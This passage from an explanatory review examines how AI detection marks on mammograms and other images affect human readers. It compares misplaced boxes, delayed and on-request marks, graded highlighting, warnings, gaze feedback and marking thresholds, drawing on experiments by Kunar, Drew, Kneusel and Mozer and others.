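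| Cancers missed | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no marks in use | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Experiment 2, box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Experiment 2, box elsewhere | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Experiment 2, no box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

When cancers were rare, people with marks missed about 11.5% of them overall, compared with 10.2% in the group without marks. The simulated AI marked only 60% of the cancers, below the formula's break-even point of about 69%.

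Most of the harm came from images without a box. On those images, people missed more than twice as many cancers as the group that never had marks, a statistically significant difference. With a misplaced box, misses rose from 10.2% to 14.8%, which could be due to chance. In this experiment, the rarity of cancers seems to have strengthened people's tendency to be reassured by the absence of a box more than their tendency to fixate on a box.

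The odds may explain why. In the sessions with rare cancers, 20 of the 3,750 images without a box contained a cancer (0.5%). Of the 1,190 images with a box on harmless tissue, 20 had a cancer somewhere else (1.7%). A cancer was therefore about three times as likely in these images as in those without a box, which gave people more reason to keep looking. They also answered "absent" a little more slowly with a box (0.75 seconds) than without one (0.67 seconds), though both times were shorter than the 0.93 seconds for the group without marks.

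These comparisons are between different groups. In the sessions with rare cancers, the people with marks searched 5,000 images while the others searched 1,000, so boredom may account for some of the additional misses. The box also covered more than a third of a typical image, which left less of the mammogram for people to neglect.

In their 2020 letter experiments, Drew and colleagues found that simple marks did more harm when targets were rare (10% prevalence). They also tested marks on request, where people clicked on an area to get the software's assessment of it. People using these found as many unmarked targets as people without marks did.

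Kunar points out that the researchers compared each kind of display only to having no marks, never to the other kind. Their results therefore do not establish that marks on request are better than simple ones.

### Finding a tumour and misjudging it

Kunar and colleagues' last three experiments made the search more like real screening. Participants looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign, and said which kind they had found. Masses appeared in half of the images in some sessions and in 4% in others. The third experiment had no marks, the fourth had boxes, and the fifth repeated the sessions in which masses were common, with new participants.

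In the fourth experiment, people missed about a quarter of the cancers outside a misplaced box, whether masses were common (24.8%) or rare (24.4%). Without marks, the miss rates in the third experiment were 8.5% and 20.0%. A misplaced box added about 16 percentage points to the miss rate when masses were common and only about four when they were rare. Drew and colleagues found the opposite, so rarity does not always make marks more harmful. Kunar's team suggests that keeping several kinds of mass in mind was so hard that people relied on the boxes however common the masses were.

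Boxes also affected how people judged the masses they found. When a cancer lay outside the box and people noticed it anyway, they correctly called it a cancer 60% of the time, compared with 74% when there was no box. Combining the two stages, and averaging over common and rare masses, gives these approximate outcomes for every 100 cancers:

| | Experiment 3, no marks in use | Experiment 4, box on the cancer | Experiment 4, box elsewhere | Experiment 4, no box |
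|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 14 | 3 | 25 | 15 |
| Found but called benign | 15 | 27 | 30 | 22 |
| Found and called cancer | 70 | 70 | 45 | 63 |

When the box was misplaced, radiologists missed more cancers by misjudging them than by failing to notice them. In screening, calling a cancer benign can be as harmful as overlooking it, because either way the radiologist has no reason to recall the woman.

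Whether the marks helped therefore depends on the measure. Six in ten cancers had a box on them, so in the fourth experiment people with marks missed about 9% of all cancers, compared with 14% for people without marks. But people with marks correctly identified only 64% of all cancers as cancers, compared with 70% for people without marks. In the fifth experiment, the two groups were nearly equal on both measures. Each experiment had its own 24 participants, so differences of a few points between experiments are not reliable.

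Kunar and colleagues suggest that people came to believe that the boxes marked cancers, so anything outside a box was probably benign. But the boxes surrounded benign masses just as often, so they gave no grounds for this belief. And if people had assumed that everything outside a box was benign, they should have classified more benign masses correctly there than when there was no box. Instead, they classified 70% correctly outside a misplaced box and 74% with no box. People may have looked at masses outside the box too briefly to tell cancers from benign masses, but the experiment did not track their eyes.

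Boxes on harmless tissue also led to more false alarms. In the fourth experiment, people reported a mass in almost half of the mass-free images with a box and in about 30% of those without one. In the third experiment, the false-alarm rate was 11% to 13%. Some of the improvement in detection therefore came from people being more willing to report masses anywhere. The fifth experiment had far fewer false alarms than the fourth, 11% with a box and 7% without, and it is unclear why.

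False alarms matter more when targets are rare. Kunar and colleagues give the prevalence of cancer in British screening as 0.86%, or 86 cancers among 10,000 women. With a six-point rise in sensitivity, as in the letter experiment, radiologists would find about five more of these cancers, but for each one-point fall in specificity they would recall about 99 more healthy women. An AI whose marks raise sensitivity could still do more harm than good if radiologists accept too many of its false marks.

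### Readers with less to gain

The gain from a correct mark depends on who is searching. According to Müller and colleagues, Alberdi and other researchers reported in 2008 that marks on mammograms improved the performance of low-ability readers and worsened that of high-ability readers.

The formula shows how this could happen even if both kinds of reader respond to the marks in the same way. Suppose one reader finds 60% of the cancers unaided, another finds 92%, and the AI marks 75% of them. With the AI, both readers find 97% of the marked cancers, and their detection rates for the unmarked ones fall by 20 percentage points.

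| | Weaker reader | Stronger reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without marks | 60% | 92% |
| Gain on marked cancers | 37 points | 5 points |
| Loss on unmarked cancers | 20 points | 20 points |
| Sensitivity with marks | 83% | 91% |
| Break-even point | 35% | 80% |

The weaker reader benefits from any AI that marks more than about a third of the cancers. The stronger reader benefits only if the AI marks at least four in five, because she would have found nearly all of the marked cancers anyway. The pair's average sensitivity rises from 76% to 87%, so her small loss isn't visible in the average.

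Skilled readers may neglect the rest of the image less than this example assumes, which would lower their break-even point. The 12 Dutch radiologists in Gommers's first study were already accurate without AI and still improved with it, but the AI they used was better than they were.

Differences between readers also matter when a study finds no overall effect. Müller and colleagues, citing Alberdi's work, note that readers who seem on average to ignore the marks may be responding to them in opposite ways that cancel out.

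## Ways of showing marks that keep people searching

A remedy for anchoring has to help people find more of the targets the AI leaves unmarked without losing much of the benefit of correct marks. Designers can change when a mark appears, what it looks like, what people learn about it beforehand, and how readily the AI draws one. They can also show people which parts of an image they have not looked at. These changes affect different steps of the search. Most of the evidence comes from students or online volunteers using a simulated AI.

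### Marks after a first search

A mark that appears only after someone has searched an image and answered cannot draw their eyes during that search. Kunar tested this with 20 students who had no training in reading mammograms, using red boxes as marks. In one session, any box was on the mammogram from the start. In the other, the students answered without boxes, then saw the same mammogram with its box, if it had one, and answered again.

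Each session had 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted in. Of those 100, 60 had a box on the cancer, 20 had a box somewhere else, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the cancer-free mammograms also had a box.

| | Boxes from the start | Boxes after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed overall | 29% | 21% |
| Cancers missed, box on the cancer | 6% | 11% |
| Cancers missed, box elsewhere | More | Significantly fewer |
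| Cancers missed, no box | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| False alarms | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The delay helped most when the box was misplaced, which is when anchoring does harm. But it also nearly doubled misses when the box was correctly placed. Kunar suggests that students who had already answered "absent" tended to stick to that answer, and that a box is easier to dismiss when it appears late.

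Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the share of cancers the AI marks. The overall figures imply that late boxes prevented at least 14 misses for every 100 cancers the AI failed to mark, but caused five extra misses for every 100 it marked correctly. At those rates, late boxes reduce total misses only if the AI marks fewer than about three-quarters of the cancers. (The limit is about 85% if the published averages give equal weight to every mammogram rather than to each of the three kinds.) With an AI that marks a larger share, people would find more cancers overall if the boxes were shown from the start, though they would still miss more of those outside a misplaced box.

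It is also unclear how the late boxes helped. Students took 1.25 seconds on average over their first answer and only 0.52 seconds over the second, so they are very unlikely to have searched the mammogram again. Kunar thinks they trusted the AI to have noticed something they had missed. But the experiment did not ask where the cancer was, so if a misplaced box led a student to change her answer to "present" on a mammogram with cancer, that counted as a find. If this had happened often, false alarms should also have risen on cancer-free mammograms with a box, but they were no higher than when boxes were shown from the start. Asking people to click on the cancer would show whether they had located it.

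Radiologists may gain less from the delay. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) summarises a 2004 study by Zheng and others in which marks had little effect when they appeared after the radiologist's own interpretation. When the marks appeared with the image, radiologists did worse, mainly because they found fewer of the unmarked targets. Timing made little difference to accuracy in Gommers's follow-up, but that study did not test misplaced marks.

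### Does a promised second look weaken the first?

Du-Crow and others object that people may search an image less carefully when they expect the AI to check it after them. The researchers call this expectation a safety net. Kunar reports that they tracked people's eyes and found that the first search covered less of the image when AI marks would follow than when people had no AI.

The marks can make up for some of that loss. Let *F* be the share of targets that people find in the first search, *s* the share of the remaining targets that the AI marks, and *a* the share of those marks that people accept. Their final sensitivity is

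*F* + (1 − *F*)*sa*

Suppose that people without AI find 81% of the targets, as in the first letter experiment. Suppose also that the AI marks three-quarters of the targets they miss, and that they accept half of those marks. Their first search could then get worse until it found only 70% of the targets before the final figure fell below 81%. If the AI marked only 40% of the missed targets, because it had trouble with the same ones people do, the first search could fall only to 76%. In both cases, people would miss more of the targets the AI had not marked, but the overall average would not show this.

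Kunar argues that her results count against the objection, since students missed fewer cancers with late boxes. However, she compared late boxes with boxes shown from the start and had no group without AI. Her students could have searched less carefully than they would have alone and still missed fewer cancers than they did with boxes shown from the start.

In the first Dutch study, radiologists covered less of the breast before they clicked for the marks than they did without AI. This offers some support for the idea that people treat the marks as a safety net, although the difference has other possible explanations. A proper test would track people's eyes both when they search knowing that marks will follow and when they search without AI, and would vary the order of the two searches.

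### Marks on request

Some systems show a mark only if the user asks for it. In a separate experiment, Kunar let students answer first and then choose whether to see the mammogram again with any box, which they did in only 34% of cases. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when boxes were shown from the start, but their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 30%.

Letting the students choose when to use the AI did not help them use it where they needed it. They asked for it on 40% of the mammograms with a cancer and 35% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who has overlooked a cancer has no particular reason to ask for the AI on that mammogram. When students did ask, they missed about as many cancers as when the boxes were shown from the start.

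Many of the students were also in a hurry. Kunar excluded one of the 20 because most of that student's answers in the on-request session came within a fifth of a second, and she discarded 14% of the others' answers as too fast or too slow. Students missed 32% of cancers with marks on request and 21% with late boxes, but the difference may partly reflect that she urged the students in the late-box experiment to take their time.

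Samulski and others (2010) developed a different kind of request system, which radiologists could query for a score of how suspicious a region looked. Hupse and others (2013) compared such a system with marks that appeared automatically, and Kunar reports that radiologists detected masses better with the query system. She also notes that cancers were common in that study, that readers saw some of the mammograms more than once, and that they made limited use of the system. According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, the more experienced readers relied on the marks less.

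If an AI responds only when a radiologist queries a spot, it cannot draw her attention to the wrong place, because she has already looked at any spot she asks about. It can help with decision errors if she is unsure enough to ask, but not with search errors, because it cannot lead her to a cancer she has never looked at.

In Drew and colleagues' 2020 experiments, people who used marks on request found as many unmarked targets as people without marks, which is more encouraging than Kunar's results. Drew's participants earned points for good results, and Kunar suggests that this made them use the marks more. A hospital that shows marks only on request would need to know how often its radiologists ask for them.

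### Graded marks

An AI usually gives each region a score, but a box shows only that the score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 50, regions that score 51 and 99 get the same box, and regions that score 1 and 49 get none. A graded mark shows how strong the evidence is, so people could spend less time on weak marks and could tell a region just below the threshold from one with a very low score.

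Kneusel and Mozer call graded marking "soft highlighting" and all-or-nothing marking "hard highlighting". They gave people recruited online 15 seconds to click on all ten handwritten 2s in a square of 100 digits on a pale background. A simulated AI rated how likely each digit was to be a 2. Soft highlighting made likelier digits darker, while hard highlighting made every digit rated above 50% equally dark and the others equally faint.

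Even a poor AI seemed to help when the highlighting was soft. In an experiment with 25 people, the AI misjudged about 36% of the digits, yet people found eight of the 2s in 10.7 seconds, compared with 11.4 seconds without highlighting. The researchers advise caution about this result because they found it after trying several comparisons. In another experiment, 41 people found more 2s with soft highlighting than with hard highlighting from the same AI. The advantage was small to medium.

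That comparison put hard highlighting at a strong disadvantage because the three simulated AIs misjudged 27% to 36% of the digits. As a result, about 32 to 39 of the 100 digits were dark, and only six or seven of those were 2s. Soft highlighting may have a smaller advantage over one or two boxes drawn by an AI that is usually right.

Kneusel and Mozer tested whether soft highlighting makes people stop searching too soon. They gave 31 people squares containing zero, one or two 2s and let them decide when they were done. Soft highlighting did not change how long people took to finish searching a square without a 2. When a square had two, people found more of them if a better AI did the highlighting. Random highlighting seemed to do some harm.

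This experiment is the most relevant to early quitting, but it did not include hard highlighting, so it cannot show that soft marks are safer than boxes. The reported results also do not separate out the 2s that the AI rated as unlikely, which correspond to unmarked targets. Those 2s were pale on a pale background, so they were harder to see than they would have been without AI. A display that fades whatever the AI rates as harmless could hide the targets the AI misses.

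For satellite photographs, the researchers avoided this problem by laying a red tint of varying strength over the grey picture, which kept its detail. A real neural network supplied the marks, and people searched for restaurants of a fast-food chain. Kneusel and Mozer report that soft highlighting again did better than boxes. In the first of these experiments, every photograph contained one restaurant, and people had to keep searching until they found it.

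A graded mark does not need to cover the whole image. In a laboratory task, people judging clusters of coloured dots were slightly more accurate with graded marks than with all-or-nothing ones, even when only the clusters above a threshold were marked. The equivalent in an inspection image would be a box whose colour shows the AI's confidence. However, the display contained only six clusters, so there was little to search outside the marks.

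A low score may also lead a reader to dismiss a target she would otherwise have reported, as may have happened to some of Taib's readers. Graded marks could therefore reduce search errors but add decision errors, and an experiment that records only hits and misses would not show which kind of error caused a miss.

### A box beside a wrong verdict

One experiment seems to show that boxes protect people from the AI's mistakes. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and to say whether the patient needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The researchers invented the AI's verdicts and made 12 of them wrong. They left out one radiologist who doubted the cover story.

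In two of the sessions, the radiologists saw only the AI's result, "normal" or "abnormal". In one of these, they believed the patient's file would include the result, and in the other they believed it would not. In the last session, they believed the file would include it, and they also saw a box around the suspicious region whenever the result was "abnormal".

| Radiologists' errors when the AI was wrong | No AI | Verdict, kept in the file | Verdict, deleted | Verdict and box, kept in the file |
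|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the AI called normal (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Ordered a scan for a healthy patient whom the AI called abnormal (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

With boxes, the radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had called normal, compared with 33.0% without boxes. The AI drew no box on those four X-rays, and no cancer in the experiment had a misplaced box. The experiment therefore could not have detected anchoring on a highlight, so this result does not contradict the evidence for anchoring.

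The result is instead evidence about whether a missing box reassures radiologists that an X-ray is clear. If it did, they should have missed more of these cancers in the session with boxes, but they missed fewer. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the other X-rays, leaving them more energy to search those without a box. Practice could also explain the result, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time. The difference is also only two or three missed cancers in 20 readings, since five radiologists each read four X-rays.

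Radiologists also ordered slightly fewer unnecessary scans when they believed the AI's result would be deleted from the patient's file, so that nobody would see they had disagreed with it. They missed fewer cancers too, 26.7% compared with 33.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Deleting the result addresses deference to the AI's verdict, and there is no obvious reason why it would make anyone search further after rejecting a mark.

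### Warnings

The easiest remedy is to tell people that marks can be wrong. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson compared students who read about the benefits of the marks with those who read about their dangers. Each of the three experiments had about 20 students per group, and the mammograms showed boxes from the start.

The first, mild warning told students that they were likely to miss a cancer if they used the marks incorrectly, and made no measurable difference to misses or false alarms. The second told them that people rely on the marks and fail to search properly, that the marks are often wrong, and that they should ignore them. When half of the mammograms contained a cancer, students given the second warning missed fewer of the cancers outside a misplaced box and raised fewer false alarms. They missed no more of the correctly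 marked cancers, so they evidently hadn't ignored the marks altogether.

When only a tenth of the mammograms contained a cancer, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. Kunar and Watson conclude that the warning was not enough to overcome people's tendency to miss rare targets. Cancer is much rarer in screening, so a warning may do little there to help patients harmed by anchoring.

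Even the successful experiment gives only limited support for warnings. The statistical evidence for fewer misses was weak. The researchers had also told the comparison group that the marks were accurate and that they should use them, which may have made those students search less than usual. The warned students answered slightly faster on average, in 1.6 seconds compared with 1.7, so the warning does not seem to have worked by making people search longer.

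It would also make little sense for a hospital to pay for AI marks and then tell staff to ignore them. Telling staff how often the AI misses targets, and what kinds it misses, would be more practical. Kunar and Watson's results for the mild warning suggest that a general reminder is not enough, but they did not test this more specific information.

### Showing people where they have looked

People are bad at remembering where they have already searched, so it seems reasonable to show them. Drew and Williams tested this on 109 people across six experiments in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*. Participants searched for a small, faint coloured shape, which was hidden in an outdoor photograph in most experiments. An eye tracker followed their gaze, and software divided the picture into 24 cells.

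In the first three experiments, people could hold down a key to see a red tint over the cells they had not looked at or, in another version, over those they had. In the fourth, a grey layer covered every cell and cleared from each one only as the person looked at that cell. In the last two, people gave an answer, saw the ten cells they had viewed least, and could then change their answer.

Only the fifth experiment showed a benefit. Accuracy, which the researchers calculated as the share of targets found minus the share of false alarms, was 0.79 with feedback and 0.66 without. When they repeated the experiment with more frequent targets in the sixth, there was no difference (0.84 and 0.85). The benefit in the fifth also did not come from pictures where the target was in one of the ten highlighted cells. Those made up only about 8% of the pictures with a target, and people did no better on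 them. Drew and Williams concluded that the positive result was probably a fluke. They added that Peltier and Becker found no benefit from similar feedback in three of four experiments.

The 8% figure helps explain why the feedback failed. Feedback about neglected areas can prevent only search errors, but people had nearly always spent some time near the target and missed it because they did not recognise it. Forcing people to look everywhere is not enough either, since the grey layer made them much slower without making them more accurate.

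However, none of these people used AI marks, so it is still unknown whether feedback would undo the effect of a misplaced mark. Feedback can help more when people never look at the target, and in the chocolate experiments, misplaced boxes stopped many participants from looking at the fault at all.

Drew and Williams suggest that better feedback would account for where targets are likely to be. A roadside bomb, for example, is unlikely to be in a pond. An AI's scores could indicate likely locations. For example, the software could prompt a radiologist about a moderately suspicious region only if she was about to clear the image without having looked there. This would avoid drawing her eyes during the main search and would spare her most of the unnecessary marks. It would not help her find a cancer that the AI rates as harmless. Drew and Williams also mention work by Deza and others suggesting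 that gaze data could help people decide when to stop searching.

### How many marks to show

Whoever sets up a detection system must choose a threshold, the score above which it draws a mark. A lower threshold leaves fewer targets unmarked but puts more marks on harmless regions. The table shows two hypothetical settings for 1,000 mammography examinations, ten of which contain a cancer. It is based on two seconds to check a mark, roughly the extra time Taib's readers spent on mammograms with at least four marks.

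| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked | 7 | 9 |
| Cancers left unmarked | 3 | 1 |
| Marks on harmless regions | 300 | 2,000 |
| Share of marks that are on a cancer | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Time spent checking marks | 10 minutes | 67 minutes |

With about an hour of work, the lower threshold could help readers find up to two cancers they would otherwise miss. That seems worthwhile if they examine every mark properly, but they may not when only one mark in 220 is on a cancer. Each mark that isn't on a cancer could also lead to a false alarm or draw attention away from an unmarked cancer.

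An AI that is rarely wrong about any single spot can still put several false marks on an image. The neural network that Kneusel and Mozer used for satellite photographs correctly rejected 99.5% of the patches without a restaurant. But each photograph contained so many overlapping patches that the software typically drew six boxes on it, and at most one of them could be right.

A generous threshold for marking can lead radiologists to find more cancers but also to recall more healthy women. The older mammography software described in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* placed 2.8 marks per case. With the marks, 19 radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of their readings of the difficult cancer cases, up from 32.2%, and recalled 23.9% of cancer-free women, up from 16.9%. All 19 recalled more healthy women, and 17 found more cancers. If the same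 changes occurred among 10,000 women in British screening, where 0.86% have cancer, radiologists would find eight or nine more cancers and recall about 690 more healthy women. The real gain in cancers found would probably be smaller, because radiologists had already overlooked the cancers in this study once.

Newer software can also mark too many findings. *Navigating the Spectrum*, which compared AI and radiologists on chest X-rays, reports that the AI alone listed 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who used it. If those radiologists added no findings, they rejected about four in ten of the AI's. If they accepted a harmless shadow as a nodule, the patient could have an unnecessary CT scan.

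The threshold for showing a mark can be too high or too low. In a 2001 study that Kneusel and Mozer summarise, Zheng and others varied the accuracy of the marks they showed to trained radiologists. Marks helped when the software caught 90% of the targets and placed, on average, one stray mark for every two images. When the software caught fewer targets or placed more stray marks, the radiologists did worse than they did without marks, in both cases mainly because they missed more of the unmarked targets.

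The best threshold for the AI alone may not be the best one for the people who use it, because the threshold may also affect how they search. In the 2024 letter experiment, reliable circles made people miss more of the Ts outside them, but unreliable circles did not. A low threshold makes each mark less reliable, so it might weaken anchoring as well as leave fewer targets unmarked. Zheng's radiologists did not respond that way, perhaps because several stray marks on one image take time and attention even from somebody who distrusts them. A hospital can find the best threshold for its readers only by testing them at several settings.

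Lowering the threshold also does not help with targets that the AI scores close to zero. Even the very low threshold in Taib's study left some cancers unmarked.
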